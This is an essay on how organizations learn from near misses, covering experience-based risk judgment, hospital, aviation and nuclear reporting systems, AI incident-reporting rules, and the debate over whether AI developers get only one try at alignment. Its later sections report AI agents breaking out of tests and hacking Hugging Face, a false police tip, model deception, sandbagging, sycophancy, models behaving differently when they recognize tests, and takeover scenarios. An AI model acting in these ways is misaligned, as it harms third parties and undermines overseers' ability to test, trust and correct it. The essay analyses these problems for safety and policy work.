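Learning from near misses is a special case of learning about rare events from experience. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) compared people who read the probabilities in a gamble with people who had to learn them by trying it. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (2021) describes the usual design, in which participants see two buttons on a screen that pay out with unknown probabilities. In the sampling version, they click as often as they like for free and then make one choice that counts. In the partial-feedback version, every click counts, much as every flight or shift does for an organization.

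Researchers have commonly found that people give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn about them from experience, according to *Aberrant decision-making as a risk factor for falls in aging* (2024). Small samples can produce this underweighting. *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* (2024) reports that people typically click 11 to 19 times per problem, or about five to ten times per button.

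Suppose one button always costs $2 a click, while a second costs nothing on 95 percent of clicks and $60 on the other 5 percent. The second button is worse because it costs $3 a click on average. But someone who tries it ten times has a 60 percent chance of never seeing the loss and will then naturally prefer it. The other 40 percent of people see the loss at least once, so the button looks at least twice as costly to them as it is. The samples are accurate when averaged over everyone, but most people conclude that the second button is free.

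To test whether people err only because their samples are small, or also misjudge what they have seen, researchers can make sure that participants see the rare outcome exactly as often as its probability implies. *Probabilistic Representation Differences* cites several studies in which a gap between description and experience remained after researchers removed the sampling error, and attributes it to how people remember and evaluate outcomes. People may give more weight to recent outcomes, which usually don't include a rare one. A 2018 meta-analysis by Wulff and colleagues also found that a gap remained, but that small samples were the largest cause of the overall gap.

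However, a gap doesn't prove that experience leads people to underestimate rare events, because they may overestimate them both times. For example, people might treat a 5 percent risk as 10 percent when they read about it and as 7 percent after seeing a full sample. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, Aydogan and Gao (2020) had people draw every outcome in the set, so that their experience matched the true probabilities. The gap remained, but the study found no evidence that people gave rare outcomes too little weight. The evidence that people neglect rare events is therefore much stronger for small samples than for complete ones.

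Organizations never get a complete sample of catastrophes, so the small sample is the more serious problem for them. A supervisor may have worked hundreds of shifts without seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 shifts. A new employee who has read the failure rate in a manual may take the danger more seriously than the supervisor does, and if the manual is right, the new employee is better informed.

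### Reminding people to look for danger

Tinsley wrote in 2023 that organizations sometimes fail to learn from near misses because of poor leadership, but that more basic psychological factors also matter. If people tend to see near misses as successes, leaders may be able to prompt them to look more closely. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) reports three studies that tested this with MBA students and NASA managers. Participants examined near misses more critically when messages stressed accountability, the project's significance or the need to avoid risk.

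*Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* examined whether near misses are easier to recognize in a climate for safety, where staff sense that leaders put safety above other goals. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) reports that Dillon, Madsen and their co-authors analyzed NASA's records of anomalies on unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA recognized more of these anomalies as near misses in periods when its leaders emphasized safety and the significance of its projects. Madsen adds that talking about safety is not enough, because employees are good at telling what their managers really value.

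This is the best evidence that the experimental findings carry over to a working organization, because the records come from real missions. But leaders' priorities were not assigned at random. Leaders may emphasize safety after an accident, when engineers would be paying more attention anyway, or when a project has unusually many problems to report. The experiments avoid this problem, but their participants read one message and rated one project an hour later, so the experiments did not test whether people keep up that attention for years.

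More criticism is also useful only if it is directed at the right events. Suppose a space agency has 1,000 anomalies, 20 of which could have destroyed a mission. Before a safety campaign, staff flag five of the 20 and 50 of the harmless ones. Afterwards, they flag 15 of the 20 and 300 of the harmless ones. The campaign has tripled the number of dangerous anomalies that staff catch, but it has also raised the number to investigate from 55 to 315, and the share that are dangerous has fallen from 9 percent to 5 percent. The campaign is probably worthwhile if the agency hires more investigators. With the same number of investigators, each anomaly would get less than a fifth of the attention it got before, and the investigators might miss the additional dangers that staff had flagged.

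The cue about accountability is the hardest to transfer from experiments to real organizations. Participants judge an imaginary manager and lose nothing by being strict. But the person who first notices a real near miss is often the one who caused it, so the same cue could make that person more careful, more secretive or both.

### From one reader to an organization

Unlike a person reading a story, an organization can employ specialists, specify in advance which events they must investigate, and require calculations in place of impressions. The American nuclear regulator's precursor scores work this way, so a harmless outcome does not by itself lower them. If the problem is how risky events feel to people, this is a good remedy, at least for events that the risk model covers.

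Organizations don't always use such procedures consistently. *Valuing Rigor in the Risk Management Process* (Dillon, Klein and colleagues, 2019) compared seven projects at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center that were in the same class and at the same stage. Over two years, the projects documented 2, 4, 17, 21, 26, 65 and 121 risks. Some projects were no doubt more difficult than others, and there is no correct number of risks to record, but the project with 121 probably wasn't 60 times as dangerous as the project with two. Dillon and colleagues also found that some managers did only the minimum required.

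They also asked ten project managers to rate, from 1 to 5, how important various methods were to their decisions about risk. Sessions in which the team tried to imagine what could go wrong averaged 4.1. Reviews by outside experts averaged 3.0, and probabilistic risk assessments, which calculate the chance of failure, came last at 2.7. Ten managers are too few for firm conclusions, and they may have been right that they learned little new from the lower-rated methods. But an organization would also use outside reviews and risk calculations to correct a team that had become too comfortable with its near misses, and such a team would be unlikely to ask for them.

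Writing down a risk can make people more comfortable with it. Dillon and colleagues cite research in which project managers were more willing to continue when a problem occurred that they had already identified, because they took an expected problem as a sign that the project was on track. A team that had predicted and recorded a leak could feel reassured when it happened, because the forecast was right. This resembles how shuttle engineers came to accept O-ring damage. Writing down a stopping limit in advance would help here too.

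If each member of a five-person review board independently has a 30 percent chance of seeing a near miss as a sign of vulnerability, the chance that at least one member does is 83 percent, compared with 30 percent for a single manager. That member may not be able to persuade the others, and Dillon calls for research on which interpretation prevails when people with different experiences of near misses decide together.

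## Reporting systems: which incidents are recorded, and who gets to learn from them

A review board can discuss only the near misses it hears about. Others don't reach it because nobody notices them, nobody reports them, or nobody acts on the reports. In *Learning from Incidents*, Cooke (2003) divides the learning process into steps, from identifying an incident to correcting its cause, and argues that the process works well only if every step does.

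For a 2012 study by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, reviewers read the medical records of Medicare patients and found 293 cases in which hospital care had harmed someone. Staff had reported 40 of these to their hospital's incident reporting system. The hospitals investigated 28 of those 40 and changed a policy or practice after five.

Fewer than 2 percent of the harmful events therefore led to a change. Many didn't need one, since the same office judged only 44 percent of such events preventable, and one change can address several. If staff had reported all 293 and hospitals had acted on the same share of reports, there would have been about 37 changes. But investigators would have had seven times as many reports to read. Cooke warns that if the threshold for reporting is too low, an organization may receive more reports than it can investigate, so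 hospitals that collect more reports may simply leave more of them uninvestigated.

### How much goes unreported

Hospital administrators told the inspector general that staff had not considered about six in ten of the harmful events reportable. Another quarter were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. More events seem to have gone unreported because staff were confused about what to report than because they were afraid, although administrators may not know how afraid their staff are.

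Classen and colleagues (2011) compared ways of finding harm in 795 patient records from three American hospitals. Trained reviewers searched the records for clues, such as a dose of an antidote, and then checked whether care had harmed the patient. They found 354 harmful events, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four.

Reviewers can find only harm that leaves a trace in the record. A nurse who notices a wrong dose before giving it usually leaves no trace there, so neither study shows what share of near misses staff report.

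Injuries at work are easier to recognize, but many still go unrecorded. Rosenman and colleagues (2006) matched several sets of records in Michigan, including compensation claims, and estimated that the national survey of employers had missed 61 to 68 percent of work-related injuries and illnesses. Probst and colleagues (2008) found that construction companies where workers thought management cared little about safety failed to report 81 percent of reportable injuries, compared with 47 percent at companies with a better safety climate. If one company of each kind had 100 reportable injuries, the first would report 19 and the second 53, and a regulator who trusted the figures would inspect the company with the better climate. Cooke has a similar doubt about a study of oil refineries, some of which reported no spills and supplied no injury data.

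Engineers can also notice a failure and fix it without passing on what they learned. For *Learning From Software Failures* (2026), Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues interviewed ten engineers who work on flight software at a national space research center. They expected good learning practices because the center supports space missions in which reliability is critical. But the engineers described no formal process for drawing lessons from failures. Eight of the ten said documenting lessons was informal and up to the individual, and most knew little about the organization's wikis. When a familiar problem recurred, they looked for a colleague who remembered it, usually the same senior engineer. That engineer had questionnaires for reviewing failures, but nobody else mentioned them. All ten had seen the same types of problem recur.

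The sample was only ten engineers from one department, two of whom were co-authors of the study, and the department may be unusually informal because it also does research. However, five interviews at four other organizations, in defense, health care, manufacturing and the car industry, gave much the same results. One engineer in the car industry didn't know whether anyone checked that the repairs agreed on after a failure were made.

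### Finding events that nobody reports

Clearer definitions help when people see an event and misjudge it. For events that people don't see, organizations can search records kept for other purposes, as Classen's reviewers did. Many airlines download data from their aircraft after each flight and have a computer flag anything outside set limits. With a limit on approach speed, the steep, fast landings at Burbank would have counted as near misses.

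In the hospital comparison, searching records found nearly 90 times as many events as staff had reported. That is strong evidence that searching finds more events, but it doesn't show that patients became safer as a result. A search finds only what someone has told the computer or reviewer to look for, so it works best for dangers that people already understand.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

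On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

The FAA started a reporting program the next year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and dispatchers now send the Aviation Safety Reporting System about 100,000 reports a year.

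NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the reports and sometimes telephone the people who wrote them. They then remove the name and send the identifying part of the form back as proof of filing. If several pilots describe the same confusing taxiway sign, for example, the analysts can alert the airport and the FAA, but NASA can't make the airport replace the sign. The analysts also put anonymized reports in a public database and publish some in a newsletter, so a pilot at one airline can learn from a mistake at another.

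In return, reporters get limited immunity. The FAA may not use the report itself to punish them. If it learns of the violation in some other way, it can record the violation, but it will not fine them or suspend their license as long as they broke the rule unintentionally, filed the report within ten days and have had no other violation in five years. The immunity does not cover accidents or crimes.

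In 2001, Denmark passed a law that made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected the people who filed them. According to a 2004 report by the Global Aviation Information Network, Danish controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Danish airspace can't have become that much more dangerous in a year, so controllers must have left many incidents unreported before the law, although some of the new reports were probably about trivial events.

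Immunity also affects which mistakes people report. A pilot whose error appeared on a controller's radar has more reason to want protection than one whose error nobody saw. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how often something happens, and NASA warns against using it that way. The reports are much better evidence that a hazard exists.

### Why nuclear operators checked on one another

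American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. They had realized that an accident at any plant could lead the government to close all of them. This is why Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. Most of the utilities were also regional monopolies, so they didn't lose customers by telling one another about their faults.

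Before 1979 nobody made sure that other operators heard about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. INPO's staff now study events at every plant and send recommendations to the others. About every two years, a team that includes employees of other utilities visits each plant and checks whether its managers have carried out the recommendations. INPO then grades the plant and shares the grades privately with the utilities' chief executives. A bad grade is embarrassing and can raise the plant's insurance premium.

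Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. INPO may have helped, but the NRC tightened its rules and utilities improved their equipment over the same period, so we can't tell from the decline how much INPO contributed. Pressure from other utilities was not always enough. INPO had criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC shut it down in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

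Even warnings that reach the right people can fail to prevent damage, as later happened at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. In 2002 workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. In 1991 French engineers had found the kind of cracking that caused the leak, and American operators had known since the 1980s that boric acid could corrode steel. The plant's managers, INPO and the NRC all had access to these lessons, but none of them made sure someone cleaned the lid and inspected it properly.

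The public can't see INPO's evaluations. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's refusal to release INPO reports, partly because utilities might otherwise stop providing them. Secrecy probably makes operators more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether INPO is strict enough.

### The rules for AI incidents

AI developers, too, could all face restrictions after a disaster at one company, but they also compete for customers. Governments have begun to require or request incident reports from them. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires developers to report breakouts, in which an AI agent escapes the limits of its test environment. An agent is a system that carries out tasks by using other software. The table shows the main rules as of December 2026.

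| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Harm from a catastrophic risk; injury or death from loss of control of a model or from theft or tampering with it; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State emergency services office; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police | Only some cases of deception |
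| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | A new state AI office | Essentially the same |
| EU AI Act, in force | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of fundamental rights | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not required |
| White House task force's demand, October 2026 | Incidents involving a developer's models, not further defined | Immediately | Federal officials, through a process still in preparation | Not specified |
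| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance, voluntary | Significant uninstructed actions by an AI agent that compromise its operator's controls | None | NIST and NSA; CISA where the law requires; the public where appropriate | Yes |

The American state laws set a high threshold for mandatory reporting. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research group GovAI. Fischer and Presta say that no breakout has clearly met it, and that a similar law in Illinois, which also takes effect in 2027, uses essentially the same definition. The rules are almost the reverse of the aviation system, which collects close calls and leaves accidents to other investigators.

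The main exception is deception, which a developer may have to report before anyone is hurt. But SB 53 requires a report only if the model uses deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Other developers will also learn little, because California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027.

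In Europe, OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack, but the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta say it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack, because the attack arguably caused none of the harms that the law lists. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. A voluntary code of practice sets more exact reporting deadlines of two to 15 days. The AI Office has good reason to demand complete reports, but a company that doubts it has to report an incident could conclude that it is safer not to. GovAI adds that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

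The White House demand is broader but much vaguer. It came from the Super Intelligence Force, a group of federal officials that President Trump set up in October to coordinate AI policy. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the group's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." *US requires AI companies to report incidents* (UA.News), which relays an Axios report, says the group called disclosure a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. The article describes no way of checking compliance and no penalty.

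Emil Michael, a senior defense official, is designing the reporting process. On October 17 task force head Jay Clayton said that a timely and comprehensive process was a central priority, and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the group was considering mandatory reporting. Michael was still working on national standards on November 12, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. On December 3 officials met six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord and agreed on dates for audits and internal controls, but the milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) do not include a reporting rule. The task force's recommendations are due in February 2027. Until then, developers do not know exactly which incidents the government wants them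 to report.

The October 16 guidance comes closest to what high-reliability theorists would want. NIST, which sets technical standards, wrote it with NSA, an intelligence agency, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that an event counts as a "control incident" whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that a near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Both definitions exclude actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking. This exclusion makes sense for studying why agents disobey, but a safeguard that failed to stop a tricked agent might also fail to stop a disobedient one.

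The guidance also says that after a report, developers should preserve evidence, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before resuming operation. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that they should check that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents. These steps are sensible but voluntary, and INPO's experience suggests that outsiders need to check whether companies have taken them. GovAI recommends that governments do this by requiring plans to fix failures and following up on them.

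### Deadlines, detection and candor

A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't help with an event that nobody has noticed. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and nobody noticed for 72 days, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive at a security company. If an event like this were reportable, the report could arrive 87 days after the event under the 15-day limit, or 75 days after it under the 72-hour limit. Detecting the event within a week would save 65 days, compared with the 12 days saved by using the shorter limit.

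Incidents are harder to detect with AI agents than with most software. Participants in a NIST workshop said that ordinary network monitoring may miss an agent's unauthorized actions, and that investigators may struggle to reproduce an incident because AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*). The October guidance suggests decoys that reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it should not, and logs that are hard to tamper with. Reviewing existing records also helps. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

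Those methods work when an agent crosses a clear boundary. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that many of the most consequential failures look like ordinary work, so users and organizations overlook them and come to treat them as normal. They offer no new data on how common this is. If they are right, an archive of dramatic breakouts could grow quickly and still contain few of the most consequential failures.

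Companies also have reasons not to report what they notice. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, would help someone suing the company as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI recommends trying safe harbors, which would give some legal protection to developers who report early and honestly. The Danish figures suggest this would bring in more reports, but they cover individual controllers rather than companies. American pilots get no immunity for accidents, so protecting a company whose agents had broken into a stranger's computers would go further than aviation does. Governments could start by protecting reports of near misses, which have no victim to compensate.

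It is unclear whether the White House favors such protection. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, citing Bloomberg, says in *US recommendation to AI companies on reporting cybersecurity incidents* (title translated from Arabic) that the task force urged agencies at the November meeting to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies hit by AI-driven attacks. Geller's version seems more likely, because the administration's own statement, as CNA reports it, also concerns organizations reporting attacks on themselves. If Geller's version is right, the relief would do little to encourage a developer to report what its own agents had done.

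### Developers and victims outside the system

Most of the legal duties apply only to the largest developers. SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the EU presumes that its strictest rules apply above 10²⁵. Matias and Zhang criticize New York's law for also defining its scope by the money and computing power used in training. They argue that risk also depends on how much an agent can do without supervision, which tools it has and where people use it. A small company could give a fairly weak model access to a hospital's computers and have no duty to report any resulting incidents.

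Models that anyone can download create another gap, because the original developer usually can't see what people do with them. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, the people running the infected machines would have the best evidence. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to extend to everyone along the supply chain, with standard forms and a system that makes reporting easy. They also warn that New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting.

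Starting with the largest developers is still reasonable if the main aim is to learn about catastrophic risks, since they usually have the most capable systems and can afford investigators. Hundreds of thousands of agent tools are already in use, so requiring reports of every malfunction would produce the flood of reports that Cooke warns about. A wider system would need a narrow definition of what to report, but the hospital studies suggest that even trained staff often misunderstand such definitions.

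Victims could also report incidents. The TechRadar article criticizes the October guidance for addressing the companies that train and test agents but not the organizations those agents break into. Its author sells security services to such organizations, but the point is good. A victim's logs are a record that the agent did not write, and GovAI notes that the public learned of some recent incidents from companies that AI agents had breached.

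## The argument that AI developers get one try at the worst failure, and the replies

Better reporting would give AI developers more incidents to learn from, but those incidents would not include the failure they most need to avoid. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that people can't manage existential risks by trial and error because there is "no opportunity to learn from errors." He defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential.

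Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that AI developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try." Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and the first critical try is the first time a system could cause an irreversible catastrophe if its safety measures failed. Yudkowsky thought that scientists could solve alignment if they had a hundred years and could retry as often as they liked.

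The argument has four steps:

1. Some failure of an advanced AI system would be irreversible.
2. Safety measures must therefore work the first time such a failure is possible.
3. Earlier, safer trials differ from that occasion in ways that matter.
4. So developers cannot rely on trial and error to make the measures work.

### Whether an AI failure could be irreversible

Most AI failures are easy to survive. If a chatbot invents a court case, a lawyer is embarrassed and the developer tries to fix the problem. The one-try argument depends on a failure that takes away people's ability to correct it, usually an AI takeover. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, described a takeover in lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). AI systems would pursue their own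 goals, and a person trying to stop them would have as little chance as someone trying to stop the US military.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the case into six claims about the period to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build AI systems that plan and act with advanced abilities | 65% |
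| They will have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that people still want to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems will seek power in very harmful ways | 65% |
| This will grow until humans have permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. His numbers are one person's judgments, but they take trial and error into account. He thought that even if AI systems were already seeking power and doing great harm, people would more likely than not stop them in time, partly because smaller failures would alert them.

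The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more doubtful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, because organizations change slowly and are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. They expect people to keep control of important decisions, so a system would need much more than intelligence to gain irreversible power.

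There are no past cases that could settle this, so Christiano says that any probability is a subjective opinion. But the argument doesn't require a takeover to be likely. If there is even a 5 percent chance that the failure is permanent, developers can't plan to learn from it.

### One try or many

Carlsmith returned to the subject in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). He ties a critical try to the moment, if there is one, when AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. A single system might have this ability, or a group of systems might have it if they worked together. Many systems might also each seek power for their own reasons, without coordinating, and collectively leave humans with no power.

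Carlsmith thinks developers should try to keep any single system from ever being in that position. He thinks the collective versions are harder to avoid if companies use superhuman agents throughout the economy. There may then be no launch day on which everyone knows to be careful. People could hand over one task after another, each for good reasons, and pass the point of no return without noticing.

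Surviving the first critical try would not end the danger, because each more powerful system would be another critical try. If 20 successive generations each carried a 1 percent risk of an irreversible failure, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 18 percent. The first try is special only because developers have the least relevant experience at that point.

People often reply that AI will improve gradually, so developers will have time to react. Yudkowsky (2026) answers in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* with the fall of France in 1940. The French had fortified much of their border and expected the Ardennes forest to delay a German attack for days, but the Germans got through faster. The invasion was gradual in that one battalion followed another, but France could not rebuild its defenses before the next one arrived.

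A commenter on the essay put this in terms of control theory, where control is lost if a system drifts off course faster than its controller can correct it. If a developer needs six months to understand and fix a fault but trains a new model every two months, it will have trained three more models by the time the fix is ready. Gradual progress is therefore reassuring only if it is slow compared with how quickly developers can correct faults.

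Another commenter objected that a war is a single try for both sides, and one of them usually wins. Germany, for example, also had only one try against France. The objection seems right, so having only one try is weak evidence about the odds of success. Yudkowsky's pessimism also depends on his view that developers understand their systems very poorly.

### The case for learning by release

OpenAI shares some of the worry about having only one try, but draws the opposite conclusion, that it should release AI systems in steps and use what goes wrong to make the next step safer. It calls this policy iterative deployment. The company wrote in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that it had to keep learning from less powerful versions to minimize "one shot to get it right" scenarios. If people had never used a weaker system, they would face a critical try with a very powerful one without any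 practice.

*How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025) explains that OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive at a single moment, but came to see it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If abilities grow continuously, the current system is the best available evidence about the next one. Developers facing a sudden jump can only rehearse for it, which means treating today's systems as more dangerous than they are.

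This sometimes works very well. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with bad ideas. The company's tests had not caught the problem, but users noticed within days, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. The episode is a good example of Wildavsky's idea of sampling the unknown in small doses. It worked because the old version still existed and nothing stopped the company from restoring it.

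Iterative deployment also has a gap even if progress is continuous, because a system can be dangerous before anyone releases it. In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, the agents were taking part in OpenAI's own tests, so the public could not have found the problem first by using the product.

Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the case depends less on developers' good judgment. They argue that a company will not give an AI system control of something important until it has done well at less important work, and that a system that misreads its instructions would fail at that stage. They regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can look for both during development and after release. They also favor resilience, as Wildavsky did. For example, fixing weak software protects a hospital whether the attacker is a criminal, a government or an AI agent.

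Yudkowsky answers that nobody can find out whether a person is safe with a billion dollars by lending them ten. Banks do something similar when they raise credit limits in steps. This mostly works, because people who will default on a large debt have often paid a small one late, but it fails against fraudsters who pay on time until their limit is high enough and then take everything. The reply is therefore strong for AI systems that are careless or badly trained, but much less so for one that behaves well while waiting for a chance to do harm.

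Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed the disagreement in November 2025, when they published a statement of common ground with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect AI to advance very fast. Both groups agreed that alignment was unsolved, and that AI able to do nearly everything people do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in gradual learning therefore depends heavily on when they expect such AI to arrive.

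Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50 percent, while the economist Ege Erdil puts it at about 20 percent. They also disagreed about how much it matters that current AI systems mostly seem to be nice.

### Learning something and learning enough

In *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accused Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano thought the second claim was false because researchers could build small models of alignment failures and test remedies on them, much as other engineers do. He was more worried about institutions, since nothing would force a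 company to solve the problem before going ahead.

Yudkowsky denies making the second claim. He said in 2026 that people can learn from weaker systems, but only from experiments that don't kill everyone if they fail. A reader defending him in the comments said the dispute was over whether developers would learn *enough*.

An invented example shows how both men could be right. Suppose a plan for controlling a very powerful AI system could have 20 different fatal faults, each with a 30 percent chance of being present. Developers who learned nothing beforehand would have a 0.08 percent chance of success. If experiments on weaker systems let them rule out 18 of the faults, their chance would rise to 49 percent. The experiments would have made success about 600 times as likely, but the developers would still have a 51 percent chance of failing, with everyone's lives at stake.

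Settling the dispute would require knowing how many faults appear only in systems too powerful to test safely. This is the missing mass problem again, and counting the faults already found will not solve it.

Yudkowsky draws his examples mainly from space missions. NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapor had leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers had vacuum chambers and exact laws of physics, but they could not reproduce 11 months of weightlessness on the ground.

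Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976, shows how a remedy can fail. Its engineers could correct its software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to help its aging battery, but the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna at Earth, so they could send no further corrections.

These examples are a biased sample, because Yudkowsky chose missions that failed. Both Viking landers reached the surface safely at the first attempt, and Viking 1 worked for six years before it failed, although NASA had designed it to last 90 days. Carlsmith points out that people also landed on the Moon at the first attempt. He says people usually manage such things by practicing in safer conditions that are similar enough to the dangerous ones. For example, two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew to the Moon and did almost everything except touch down.

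Carlsmith thinks the central worry about AI is that developers can't practice in this way. One reason is that they understand their systems far less than NASA understood its rockets. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), explained this to Mounk. When ordinary software misbehaves, programmers can usually find the faulty line. Developers of modern AI systems adjust trillions of numbers automatically and can't find the ones that made a chatbot threaten a reporter. Without knowing the cause of a failure, they can't tell whether a more powerful system will share it.

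Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, takes a position between the two camps. According to Reed (2026), he thinks AI companies' alignment plans might work but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman. He also notes in *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* that if an experiment produces a weak model, developers notice and try again, whereas a serious enough alignment failure may be irreversible. Trial and error therefore improves AI systems' abilities more reliably than their safety.

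The other reason practice may not carry over, which is peculiar to AI, is that a system may behave differently when it detects signs of a rehearsal. Apollo 10, the rehearsal for the Apollo 11 landing, did not have this problem because the Moon was the same for both missions.

### When models recognize a test

The AI developer Anthropic said in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognize evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, which makes good behavior in tests weaker evidence of alignment (Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (2026)). A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or "sandbag," perhaps so that its developer will release it or monitor it less.

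According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI wrote in December 2026 that each generation of models is better at spotting tests. The article adds that a test that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next, and that even simulations based on real conversations can contain inconsistencies that reveal they are tests.

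Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations during real programming work. In 57 to 84 percent of test cases, the models wrote in their reasoning that someone was evaluating them, compared with 5 to 24 percent of cases in real work.

All six models respected the warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points, even though one would expect models to behave better when they think they are being graded. This is probably because many misunderstood the test. When models correctly guessed that it measured whether they respected warnings, they succeeded in 61 percent of attempts. When they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions planted by an attacker, they succeeded in only 23 percent, presumably because they took genuine warnings for tricks and ignored them.

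The real cases matched the test only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Ignoring a warning is also far less serious than seizing power. But the study suggests that recognizing a test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so developers can't correct for this just by assuming that models are more dangerous than they look in tests.

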